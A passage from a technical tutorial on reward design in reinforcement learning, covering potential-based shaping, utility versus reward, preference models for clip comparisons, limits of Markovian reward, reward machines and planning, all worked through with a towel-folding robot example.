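to the original reward R(s, a, s′). Here F is the added reward, not the flat towel. They proved that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move toward the goal, a move back loses 3 and the circling no longer pays.

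The proof follows from the cancellation. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) for every policy. The returns of all policies from a given state therefore change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The order of actions within a state also stays the same. If Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the added reward changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and Φ(s) is the same for every action. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because robots rarely learn a perfect policy.

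The theorem's converse is that if no potential produces the added reward, then in some task no policy that is optimal with it is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates this half of the theorem precisely. The converse doesn't make every other bonus harmful, but only a potential guarantees safety without anyone checking what the robot can do. Suppose the designer of the towel robot adds 3 for each successful fold, while every action still earns −1. If the robot can't unfold towels, the bonus only makes a neat fold more attractive than it already was. If it can, folding and then unfolding a towel earns −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so the robot never finishes.

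### Jobs that end and jobs that don't

In a job that ends after T steps, the total includes γ^T Φ(s_T), which differs from one final state to another. The theorem then also requires the potential to be zero in every state where the job can end. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each potential the robot receives is normally subtracted on the next step, but no step follows the final state.

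Under the designer's reward, without discounting, a neat fold from C returns 7 and stuffing the towel in the drawer returns 6. Suppose an engineer adds a fitted utility as the potential, and it assigns 5 to S (stuffed in the drawer) and 3 to N. If the engineer keeps these potentials for the final states, the neat fold returns 7 + 3 = 10 and stuffing returns 6 + 5 = 11, so the robot stuffs the towel in the drawer. If the engineer sets both final potentials to zero, the returns are 7 and 6 again.

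The right choice depends on what the utility is for. If R already describes what the owner wants and U is only a guide, the final potentials should be zero so that U can't change the outcome. If U is the owner's ranking and should determine where the towel ends up, setting them to zero discards that ranking. With no other reward, F, H, N and F, H, F, H, F would both total 0, because the last step of each subtracts all the reward the robot had earned.

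*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It considers tasks whose only reward comes from reaching a goal. With zero final potentials, every attempt that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. The paper's method keeps the final potentials so that attempts that end closer to the goal get a higher return.

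Over an infinite horizon, the change in utility alone cannot rank policies. With γ below 1 and bounded utilities, γ^T U(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, so every policy gets a total of −U(s₀), whether it folds the towel or leaves it on the floor. For example, with γ = 0.9, reaching N after three steps contributes 2.19. Keeping the towel at N then gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is −2.19, which cancels the gain.

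Using U(s) directly as the reward works much better in this setting. A robot that goes to F, H and N and leaves the towel there forever gets 1 + 1.8 + 24.3 = 27.1, while one that alternates between F and H gets 14.7. The same reward caused loitering when the robot could stop, but here it favours the neat fold because the robot keeps receiving reward while the towel stays neat. The total still reflects the average quality of the states, with early ones counting for more, rather than the quality of the final state alone. The engineer therefore needs to know whether the job ends before choosing how to turn the ranking into a reward.

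### Armstrong's partial equivalence

In his 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong concludes that utilities and rewards are equivalent when the robot knows how many steps it has, but only partly equivalent when it may go on forever.

If the number of steps is known, an engineer can turn rewards into a utility by assigning each possible world the sum of the rewards along the history that led to it. To turn a utility into rewards, the engineer picks any policy as a reference and, after each step, works out the expected final utility if the robot followed that policy from then on. The reward for the step is the change in this expectation. These rewards add up to the final utility minus the expectation at the start. The robot cannot affect that starting expectation, so maximising the rewards leads to the same behaviour as maximising the utility.

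The reference policy can be a poor one. Suppose the robot has three steps. If the reference policy is to leave the towel alone, the expected final utility is the utility of the current state, and the reward is U(s′) − U(s), as before. If the reference policy is instead to keep folding, the expected final utility at C is already 3, since three steps are enough to reach N. Spreading and folding without delay then earn 0, and wasting a step earns −1. The same plan is best under both rewards, although their values differ.

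Armstrong's "worlds" include everything the robot has observed and done, but a world state in the towel example does not include this history. Suppose each action has a reward of −1 and reaching N, the neatly folded state, adds 10. The total reward is then 7 if the robot reaches N in three steps and 5 if it takes five. No single utility for N can match both totals, though a utility of whole histories can. A ranking of final states can easily be converted into a reward, but converting a reward back into a ranking generally requires preferences about how the robot reached the final state.

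When the robot may go on forever, every bounded discounted reward still corresponds to a bounded utility, but not every bounded utility corresponds to such a reward. In a version of Armstrong's counterexample, the utility is 1 if the robot leaves a towel folded forever and 0 if it ever unfolds it. If the reference policy eventually unfolds the towel, the expected utility under that policy is 0 however long the towel has stayed folded. Every reward is therefore 0, and the robot has no reason to leave the towel folded.

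A reference policy of leaving the towel alone would work here, so the choice of policy now matters, although it made no difference when the number of steps was known. But the rewards would grow without limit, because the engineer has to divide each one by the discount that will apply to it. With γ = 0.9, unfolding the towel after 50 steps would need a reward of about −194 to have the same effect as −1 at the start.

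All of this assumes that the robot calculates its expectations perfectly. Without that assumption, Armstrong thinks a utility suits tasks where we can name the best final states, and a reward suits tasks where we know which moves are good but not where they should lead.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Engineers often show people short clips of behaviour instead of finished states, and fit a reward to their choices. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip.

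*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people judge something other than partial return. Suppose one clip shows a robot folding a flat towel in half and spreading it out again. Another shows it picking a towel up from the floor, spreading it and folding it in half. Under the designer's reward, both clips have a partial return of −2. Most people would prefer the second, in which the robot makes progress towards a folded towel.

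Knox and colleagues capture this with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results,

regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state)),

where V* is the value under the best policy. For the towel, V* is 7 at C, 8 at F and 9 at H. The clip that ends where it began has a regret of 8 − (−2 + 8) = 2, and the other has 7 − (−2 + 9) = 0. When results are uncertain, Knox and colleagues use expected results instead, so that a foolish move that happened to turn out well doesn't count as a good one.

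The regret model predicted the choices of people watching a grid-world task better than partial return did. Unlimited choices based on regret would also provably identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Partial return lacks this guarantee when choices contain no noise, when trajectories can differ in length, or when each clip shows a single step.

If people do choose by regret, software that assumes they choose by partial return learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*). The optimal advantage of an action is the return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus the return from acting optimally from the start. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

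| State | V* | Spread or fold onward | Leave alone | Stuff in the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, crumpled on the floor | 7 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| F, flat on the table | 8 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| H, folded in half | 9 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the advantage equals the original reward plus a shaping term with V* as the potential. For the fold from F to H, the original reward is −1 and the potential rises from 8 to 9, so the advantage is 0. A robot with this reward can learn quickly, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward.

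Errors in the fit can do more damage. When people compare clips of equal length, adding the same number to every advantage changes none of the predicted choices, so the data don't determine the advantages' overall level. Adding 1.5 to the towel table gives the robot 0.5 for every step it leaves the towel alone. A robot that maximises its total reward would then leave the towel alone forever, while one that takes the action with the highest number would still fold it.

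Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated choices. They predicted that the robot that summed the fitted numbers would avoid finishing the task if any loop had a positive total, and would hurry to finish if every loop had a negative total. The two ways of using the fitted numbers performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and they correctly predicted the better one in 73 of those. In the other two, both robots did nearly as well as possible. Including clips that continue past the end of the task, where nothing more can happen, partly fixed the level of the fitted numbers.

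Comparing finished states avoids much of this problem. Knox and colleagues note that regret and partial return predict the same choices when the clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events. But the wording of the question still matters. If people are asked which towel the robot should continue from, their answers reflect something closer to V* than to U. A utility fitted to those answers would partly depend on what that robot can do, even though it would appear to measure only preference.

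### When people are wrong about the robot

In the regret model, people know what the best policy would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, doubt that real people do, since one reason for building such systems is that people can't always tell what to do. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and one clip shows it moving to the left edge of a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge, near the treasure, will prefer that clip. If a program interprets this choice using a correct map of the grid, and is designed as if the person had the same map in mind, it will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

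Marklund and Van Roy score a clip by its bootstrapped return,

partial return + V(last state),

where V is the return the person expects afterwards, rightly or wrongly. The program fits the reward and V together, so mistaken hopes about the future can go into V and leave the reward alone.

Suppose a robot has one arm and can't fold, but its owner doesn't know this. One clip shows the robot spreading a towel on the table, and another shows it stuffing the towel in the drawer. The owner expects two folds to follow the spreading, so they value the first clip at −1 + 8 = 7 and the second at −1 + 7 = 6, and prefer the first. But the robot can only stuff the flat towel in the drawer later, so the first clip is actually worth −1 + 6 = 5. A program using regret would have to wrongly infer that the owner likes flat towels by at least 1 point. A program using the bootstrapped return can attribute the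 preference to the owner's expectations.

They support this with a theorem. It assumes that some reward expresses the person's preferences between endless futures, including uncertain ones, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under these assumptions, some reward and V fit the person's choices between clips, and any reward that fits them together with some V also expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. In computational experiments, they recovered the reward even when the choices rested on false beliefs about the environment.

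The second assumption requires the person to believe that what happens in a clip affects the future only temporarily. This matters for household jobs because the belief is reasonable for a towel that someone uses and washes every week, but not for one that stays in the drawer permanently.

The bootstrapped return is also the safer model when nobody knows how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy show that fitting this model recovers a suitable reward even if people choose by partial return. It also works if they choose by regret, provided that the person and the program share correct beliefs. Fitting a partial return or regret model generally fails to recover a suitable reward when people choose by bootstrapped return.

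### Using a ranking on another robot

A utility of states doesn't mention arms or motors, but it may still not work for every robot. Knox and colleagues (2023) expect a learned reward to generalise better when the environment's behaviour changes, and they give this as a reason for learning one, but they didn't measure it. The example of the one-armed robot shows why their expectation is reasonable and where it no longer holds.

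Suppose the towel is flat and every attempt to fold leaves it flat. Under the original reward, which rewards outcomes, each attempt earns −1, so the robot stuffs the towel in the drawer for a return of 6. If the engineer reuses the two-armed robot's advantages as a reward, folding earns 0 and stuffing earns −2, so the robot tries to fold forever. Using the two-armed robot's value function also leads to a worse choice at C. The robot estimates the return from spreading as −1 + 8 = 7 and prefers it to the 6 for the drawer, but spreading first leads to a return of only 5.

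Even a hand-written reward of the form R(s, a) can fail in the same way. "Nine points for folding a half-folded towel" gives the same result as "ten points for a neat towel, minus one for the effort" when folds always succeed. But if the robot's folds always fail, the first version still gives it nine points for every attempt.

Scoring states removes this dependence only if the scores describe what the owner wants from the finished state. If the owner prefers F to S only because the first robot can go on to fold the towel, the ranking will mislead a one-armed robot that can't fold. The ranking must also not depend on how a robot reaches the state. A second robot might flatten the towel with a noisy press, and a utility defined only on towel positions can't account for the owner's objection to the noise.

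Both robots must also recognise the same states. If the new robot can't tell H from N, it can't use the difference in their scores. If it can produce a rolled towel, which the owner never saw, the score for that state is a guess based on whichever features the engineer chose. Even among the original five states, the one-armed robot has to choose between F and S, which the owner never compared.

When folds can fail, the best action depends on the size of the utility differences between states as well as their order. A small error in a fitted difference could leave the actions of a robot that fails one fold in ten unchanged but alter those of a robot that fails more often.

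The time, energy and wear an action involves also depend on the robot. Spreading a towel may take one robot five seconds and another a minute, so the engineer has to measure all three for each robot and weigh them against the owner's utility.

Data from one robot in one home may not reveal which of these problems is present, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes earlier work that reduced this ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. For the towel, that could mean asking the owner, before buying a one-armed robot, about results that only such a robot would produce.

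## Preferences about how a state is reached

A utility defined on final states does not depend on how the robot reached them. Suppose the robot knocks a vase off a shelf while folding the towel, sweeps up the pieces and puts an identical vase in its place. The towel is folded and the vase on the shelf is intact, so a ranking of final states must score this job the same as one without an accident, even if the owner inherited the original vase and would prefer that it hadn't been broken.

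The order of the steps can matter too. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020) point out in *Generalized Inverse Planning* that people usually fold in both sleeves of a shirt before folding it from top to bottom. They take this as evidence that people care about more than the final shape. The habit might just be the easiest way to fold a shirt, but an owner could still want the robot to follow it.

### Three ways to include the path

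To make the robot respect such preferences, an engineer can rank whole trajectories, add rewards for actions, or record the relevant history in the state description.

Ranking trajectories can express any preference about the path, since the owner can compare a clip that includes the accident with one that doesn't. But the towel example has up to 8,000 three-step trajectories. Drago and colleagues note that planning with an arbitrary utility over trajectories is intractable, whereas a reward that depends only on the current state and action allows efficient planning.

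An action reward can penalise the accident itself. Under the designer's earlier reward, folding the towel neatly from C returns 7. If the designer subtracts 5 whenever the vase falls, and cleaning up and replacing the vase take two more actions, the return is 7 − 5 − 2 = 0. The penalty must apply only to the fall, because if the designer instead included the vase in the utility and rewarded the robot for changes in utility, the robot would lose 5 when the vase fell and regain 5 by replacing it. The designer also has to decide how bad a broken vase is compared with a crumpled towel, which the ranking of final states doesn't specify.

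The engineer can record the history by adding a fluent that becomes true when the robot knocks over the vase and stays true afterward. A state where the towel is neat and the vase has been knocked over is then different from one where the towel is neat and the vase has never been knocked over, and the owner can rank the two.

### A preference that no reward can express

Action rewards work for the vase because its fall is equally bad whatever else the robot does. They fail when the owner's opinion of one action depends on an earlier action that the state doesn't record.

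Suppose the robot makes the two folds from F to N, and can make each with its left arm (a) or its right arm (b). Changing arms means swinging across the table where the owner is drinking coffee, so the owner prefers aa and bb to ab and ba. All four sequences end at N, so a utility of final states can't separate them. A reward for each step can't express the preference either, because

[R(F, a) + R(H, a)] + [R(F, b) + R(H, b)] = [R(F, a) + R(H, b)] + [R(F, b) + R(H, a)].

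The left side is the return of aa plus the return of bb, and the right side is the return of ab plus the return of ba. Both sides contain the same four rewards, so they are equal. If aa and bb each had a higher return than ab and ba, the left side would be larger. Discounting doesn't change this, since it multiplies the rewards for the second fold by γ on both sides. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't change it either, because the towel ends up in the same state whichever arm folds it.

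The second fold alone shows the conflict. Ranking aa above ab requires a higher reward for using the left arm on that fold than for using the right, but ranking bb above ba requires a lower one. Step-by-step rewards can produce only eight of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four sequences. In each of those eight, the best and worst sequences differ in both folds, as aa and bb do.

A reward can still make the robot behave well when nothing goes wrong. If each fold gives a reward of 1 with the left arm and 0 with the right, the robot chooses aa, which the owner likes. But if something blocks the left arm during the first fold, the robot uses its right arm and then switches to the left, because that still gives more reward. The result is ba, although the robot could have done bb.

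### Which tasks a reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), studied this problem in general. They consider three ways of describing a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial order of policies
- a partial order of trajectories of a fixed length

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies' returns can differ, as long as each is higher than every unacceptable policy's return. To express either of the two kinds of order, a reward must produce returns that follow that order.

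Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of description, there are tasks that no Markovian reward can express. Their proof uses the same pattern as the two folds, but with the preference reversed, so that the agent must use each of two actions exactly once. No discount factor or transition probabilities can make that task expressible. In a more natural example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but should always move in that same direction. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward makes exactly those four policies best.

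Some inexpressible tasks don't matter in practice. In another of their examples, the task accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but an agent would behave identically under either.

Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a suitable reward exists. The return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so requiring one trajectory's return to exceed another's by at least ε gives a linear inequality. Linear programming then finds the rewards within a fixed range that make ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the program returns a reward that expresses the task. For the preference about arms, the largest possible ε is zero, which means no such reward exists.

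The test compares the acceptable policies only with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because a suboptimal policy can always be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and any such path between unacceptable and acceptable policies must pass through the fringe. For example, if the acceptable policies are aa and bb, the fringe is ab and ba, and changing aa into bb one fold at a time requires passing through one of them.

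The test takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes the list of preferences, which can be long. With five states and four actions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic policies to rank. The method also works only if rewards can be any numbers. If they must be 0 or 1, even deciding whether a reward can express a given order of policies is NP-hard.

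A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An engineer who plans to use one reward in several homes therefore has to test it against all the homes together. The linear program can do this for any finite list of environments that share the same states and actions.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers warn that such trends may not hold in other environments. Random sets probably differ from what people want, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a household would run into the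 problem.

### When a preference fits a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start with preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Such preferences always correspond to maximising an expected utility of histories. They prove that these preferences can be expressed with a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, if and only if they also satisfy a fifth axiom, "temporal γ-indifference".

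Under this axiom, adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which can depend on the step. The added step can weaken or erase the preference, but never reverse it. The preference about arms violates the axiom because the owner wants the next fold done with the same arm as the first, so changing the arm used for the first fold reverses the preference for the next.

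Completeness, one of the four original axioms, requires a judgement about every pair of histories. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an owner who can't compare two histories, even if a reward fits all their other preferences.

Several rewards together can express more than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of Markovian rewards that characterises it. In the arm example, suppose the robot gets 1 for using its left arm on the first fold and −1 for using it on the second. The total is 0 for aa and bb, 1 for ab and −1 for ba. A second reward with the opposite signs gives 0 for aa and bb, −1 for ab and 1 for ba. If the engineer requires both totals to be at least 0, only aa and bb qualify.

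This works only if the robot doesn't choose at random. A robot that tossed a coin before each fold would average 0 on both rewards but change arms half the time. The engineer also needs a planner that can meet several requirements at once, because the two rewards add up to 0 for every sequence, so maximising their sum wouldn't favour any sequence over another.

### Finding the closest reward

If no reward fits a preference exactly, the engineer can look for one that comes close. Drago and colleagues do this with a quadratic program, which minimises a squared error under linear constraints. The program starts from a total order of trajectories and chooses both a utility for each trajectory and a reward for each state, action and step. It minimises

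Σ (U(τ) − return of τ)²

over all trajectories τ. The best trajectory must have a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and each trajectory must score at least ε above the next one down. The program may otherwise choose any utilities consistent with the order, which helps it find a set that rewards can match.

If the minimum error, η*, is 0, a reward represents the order exactly. Drago and colleagues prove that otherwise a robot maximising the fitted reward loses at most 2√η* in utility compared with the best policy. For a partial order, they give each trajectory m utilities, as in the method for keeping missing comparisons, and bound the combined loss by 2√(mη*).

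We can apply the program to the arms by supposing that the owner ranks the sequences aa, bb, ab, ba from best to worst, with ε = 0.1. The returns of aa and bb must add up to the same number as those of ab and ba, but the utilities of aa and bb must add up to more. The best fit divides this excess equally among the four sequences, so each return is off by

[U(aa) + U(bb) − U(ab) − U(ba)] / 4.

U(aa) is 1, U(ba) is 0, and U(bb) must be at least 0.1 above U(ab), so the smallest possible error is 1.1/4 = 0.275 for each sequence. The total squared error η* is 4 × 0.275² = 0.3025. The bound is 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, which guarantees nothing because the utilities only run from 0 to 1.

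The program also has many equally good solutions, because only the gap between U(bb) and U(ab) affects the error. The table shows two of them.

| Sequence | Utility, solution 1 | Return, solution 1 | Utility, solution 2 | Return, solution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| bb | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.7 | 0.425 |
| ab | 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.875 |
| ba | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

With solution 1, the robot chooses aa, the owner's favourite. With solution 2, it chooses ab, which the owner ranks third, and loses 0.4 in utility. Both solutions have the same η*, so the robot's choice depends on which one the software happens to return.

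Across all the solutions, the loss can reach 0.55, half the bound. This smaller figure follows from a step in Drago and colleagues' proof. Replacing the utilities with the fitted returns changes any policy's expected score by at most the largest single error, here 0.275, so a comparison of two policies can be off by at most twice that. The theorem instead uses the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which can be much larger. If 8,000 trajectories were each off by 0.01, the theorem's bound would be 1.79, although the robot could lose at most 0.02. For a real task, an engineer should therefore check the largest error as well as η*.

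Drago and colleagues calculate the rewards with a matrix inverse, but the matrix for the two folds has no inverse. Adding 1 to both rewards for the first fold and subtracting 1 from both rewards for the second leaves every return the same, so the data can't determine a unique set of rewards. A pseudoinverse solves this by picking one of the equally good sets, without changing the fitted returns.

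### Learning the order of steps from demonstrations

Xie and colleagues instead learn a utility in which the gain from reaching a state depends on all the states the robot has already visited. They give each state a score g(s) and judge a plan by Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two orders agree. Each pair of states in the plan counts as +1 if the later state has the higher score, −1 if it has the lower score and 0 if they tie, and τ is the average. For the towel, the plan C, F, H, N has a τ of 1. The plan C, F, H, F, H has a τ of 0.6, because the robot undoes a fold and visits two states twice.

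The program repeatedly generates plans using its current scores, compares them with human demonstrations, and fits new scores with a ranking support vector machine. It fits them so that later states in a demonstration score higher than earlier ones, and demonstrated states score at least as high as those in the program's own plans. It also searches for general concepts to base the scores on, such as "all the torches" instead of "five torches", so that they still apply when the number of torches changes.

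The method's motivating example is a task in which an agent should reach a goal without first entering a bad state. Even the right action leads to the bad state with probability p. With a reward of 1 for the goal and γ = 0.8, the penalty for the bad state must be more than 0.16 if p is 0.1, but more than 0.48 if p is 0.3. A penalty of 0.3 would therefore work in the first environment and fail in the second. But a penalty of 1 would work in both, so the example shows only that a reward fitted to one environment can fail in another.

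Xie and colleagues tested their method on this task with demonstrations from the environment where p was 0.1. When they raised p to 0.3, their agent still followed the desired path as often as possible, which was 70% of the time. An agent trained with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches how often the demonstrators visited each state, headed for the bad state. The two methods differed little when p in the new environment was below 0.24, and neither learned anything useful when it was above 0.85.

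In another simulation, an agent watched the chief of a tribe perform a ritual in three stages. The chief took all five torches in stage one, either one or three pieces of bamboo in stage two, and four pieces of clay in stage three. Both methods learned the quantities and still chose correctly when each stage had six objects instead of five. But when the agent could enter the stages in any order, only the researchers' own method reproduced the chief's order, with a τ of 96.03%.

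The researchers also collected 15 good folding sequences from people and used them to teach a simulated agent, which then folded clothes of other shapes. They report only pictures of the results, without a success rate or a comparison with another method. The agent had a model of how the cloth would move, and the researchers ignored errors in its perception. The evidence that the method learns an order of steps therefore comes mainly from the two simpler simulations.

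Kendall's τ can't express every preference about the path. All four ways of using the robot's arms pass through F, H and N, so they all have a τ of 1. The plan C, F also has a τ of 1, so unless all plans have the same length, maximizing τ doesn't require the robot to fold the towel after spreading it out.

### Writing the history into the state

Any preference about the path can become a preference about states if the state description includes the whole history. Armstrong's argument that utilities and rewards are equivalent used "worlds" of this kind. Bowling and colleagues show how to construct the reward. If u is the utility of a history h, and t is the next observation and action, the reward for t is

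u(h followed by t) − u(h).

This again rewards improvement, but in histories instead of towels. The two-fold example therefore only reveals a badly chosen state description, which is easy to fix for the arms. The engineer splits H into two states, one for each arm that could have made the first fold, and subtracts 1 for changing arms. The towel then has six states instead of five, and aa and bb both score higher than ab and ba. If something blocks the left arm during the first fold, the robot now uses its right arm for both folds.

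The robot's policy needs this memory too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) notes that some distributions over trajectories cannot come from any Markovian policy. For example, a robot might toss a coin to choose an arm and then use that arm for both folds. If H doesn't include the result of the toss, the policy can't use it to choose the arm for the second fold.

But storing and using a complete history takes a lot of memory and computation. In the towel example, the number of possible histories grows by a factor of up to 20 with every step, from 8,000 after three steps to about 10¹³ after ten. A learning system will have seen almost none of them, and Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason to doubt that it is reasonable to learn general history-based rewards. Using complete histories also removes much of the computational advantage of rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in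 *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that Markovian rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. If every history is a separate state, the program has to calculate a value for every history.

A planner usually needs to remember only a few facts about how a state was reached. A reward machine stores them as a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them when certain events happen. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), this memory is enough to make a history-dependent reward Markovian again, so standard learning methods work. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example in which an agent in a simulated office earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks in the right order. The machine needs only four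 memory states, for none, one, two or all three sub-tasks completed, so there are at most four times as many states to plan over.

Each extra fact recorded in a state also gives the owner more comparisons to make. Recording whether the vase has fallen doubles the five towel states to ten and raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. The owner might settle most of the new pairs with two general rules. The first is that any state in which the vase has not fallen is better than any state in which it has, which settles 25 pairs. The second is that the towel states are otherwise ranked as before, which applies the existing judgements to the states after an accident.

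The number of states grows quickly if the owner cares about many objects. With a separate fact for each of ten breakable objects, the towel example has 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 states and about 13 million pairs, and each round of dynamic programming takes roughly a thousand times as long. The engineer could instead record only whether anything has fallen, reducing the number of states to ten. But the robot would then treat dropping a teacup as seriously as dropping the inherited vase, and once it had dropped the teacup, it would have no reason to protect the vase.

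## Planning toward preferred states

Once the state description includes everything the owner cares about, the robot can plan by finding the best state it can reach. For now, we assume every action has one known result and effort doesn't matter. We also assume the drawer is full, so the robot can't use it and the missing comparisons with S don't affect the choice. That leaves C (crumpled on the floor), F (flat on the table), H (folded in half) and N (folded neatly).

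### Searching for the best reachable state

The robot plans and acts in five steps:

1. Identify the current state.
2. Predict the state that each available action would produce, using an action model.
3. Repeat the predictions from every new state until no new ones appear.
4. Choose the state with the highest utility, and a sequence of actions that leads to it.
5. Carry out the first action, look at the towel again and return to step 1.

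Spreading the towel in state C gives F. Folding it then gives H, and folding it again gives N. The search never expands the same state twice, so with four states and three actions (leave, spread and fold) it needs at most 12 predictions. Checking every ten-action plan separately would take much longer, since there are 59,049 of them.

Ten towels have about a million combined states, but if the owner's ranking of each towel's states doesn't depend on the other towels, the robot can run ten small searches instead of one large one. It couldn't do this for an owner who wants all the towels folded the same way.

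An ordinary planner takes a goal and searches for a way to reach it. An engineer can use one with a preference ranking by requesting a plan for the top-ranked state, then for the next state down if no plan exists, and so on. This method uses only the order of the states, so any two utility functions that rank them the same way lead to the same choice.

Looking several steps ahead also lets the robot fix a towel that is badly folded in half. A robot that accepts only immediate improvements would leave the bad fold alone, because fixing it requires unfolding the towel first. A two-step search finds that unfolding and refolding leads to H. Unfolding the towel doesn't count against the plan, because only the final state has a score.

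But this also means folding and unfolding the towel several times before finishing at N is as good as going there directly. The planner needs a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the shortest plan. Breadth-first search automatically finds the shortest plan first because it examines all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on.

Replanning after every action lets the robot recover from occasional surprises. If the cloth slips during a fold, the robot sees F where it expected H and plans again from F. Replanning doesn't help if the action model is wrong. A robot whose gripper can't make the second fold would keep predicting success and trying again. It has to revise the model after repeated failures, for example by removing the second fold from its options. H then becomes the best state it can reach. If folds fail only some of the time, the model also needs probabilities.

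### Learning the parts separately

The planner combines information from four parts of the system, which exchange very little with each other.

| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | a camera image | the current state |
| Ranking | a state | its utility |
| Action model | a state and an action | the predicted next state |
| Motor control | an action, such as "fold" | movements of the arms |

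An engineer can learn the ranking, the action model and the motor control separately because they depend on different evidence. For the ranking, the owner can judge which towel is better without knowing anything about grippers. The robot can learn the action model, for example that folding a flat towel produces a half-folded one, without preference data. Motor control, such as closing a gripper on a corner, depends on the hardware and the cloth.

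*VisuoSpatial Foresight (VSF) for Physical Sequential Fabric Manipulation* describes an action model that learns to predict video of fabric from random interactions, without human demonstrations. Researchers tested an early version on smoothing and folding, both in simulation and on a surgical robot. In simulation, adding depth information to the colour images improved the folding success rate by 80%. The researchers later varied the training data, prediction model, cost function and optimisation. Their results suggest that training the model on longer movements that start from the fabric's corners made folding 76% more efficient. This training also allowed the physical robot to complete, with 90% reliability, a folding task that the earlier version couldn't do. The improvement required better data about how cloth moves, but no new information about what people prefer.

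Keeping the parts separate also makes mistakes easier to locate. If a robot stops at H, the engineer can check whether the ranking puts N below H, whether the action model predicts that N is out of reach, or whether the arm failed to make the fold. A single network that maps images directly to movements doesn't allow these checks.

The ranking and the action model have to describe states in the same way. Suppose the ranking distinguishes neat folds from uneven ones, but the action model predicts only the number of folds. The planner then can't determine which utility to give the predicted towel. Unless someone adds neatness to the action model, the planner will treat every towel folded twice alike.

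### The cloth-folding robot

Shukla and colleagues built an early system of this kind, a robot that folds clothes. They kept the ranking, the causal model and the motor control separate so that people could interpret the robot's plans.

The system learned its ranking from videos of people folding t-shirts. According to Zhu and colleagues, it extracted states from the images and learned by ranking pairs of them, on the assumption that goal states had higher utility than initial states. Nobody therefore had to label each pair by hand, as long as the people had folded their shirts successfully.

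Comparing only the first and last frames of a video avoids the false labels created by assuming that every later frame is better. But it doesn't directly rank the states in between, so the learning system has to infer their order from the features they share with the first and last states.

For example, suppose a ranking support vector machine uses two features, whether the towel is off the floor (0 or 1) and how many folds it has, and its only training pair has N above C. The smallest weights that put N one point above C are 0.2 for being off the floor and 0.4 for each fold. This gives utilities of 0 for C, 0.2 for F, 0.6 for H and 1 for N, which is the owner's order, although nobody compared F or H with anything. The stuffed towel S is off the floor and has no folds, so it ties with F. If the engineer had left out the number of folds, F, H and N would all have tied.

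The assumption about final states can also lead a robot to treat accidental results as preferred. Someone might push a mug to the edge of the table while folding a towel, so the last frame shows a neat towel and a badly placed mug. *Motion reasoning for goal-based imitation learning* addresses this problem in a related setting, where a program must infer a symbolic goal from a video. It combines task and motion planning to separate what the person intended from what happened along the way. The robot can then plan its own route to the same goal, even in a completely different environment.

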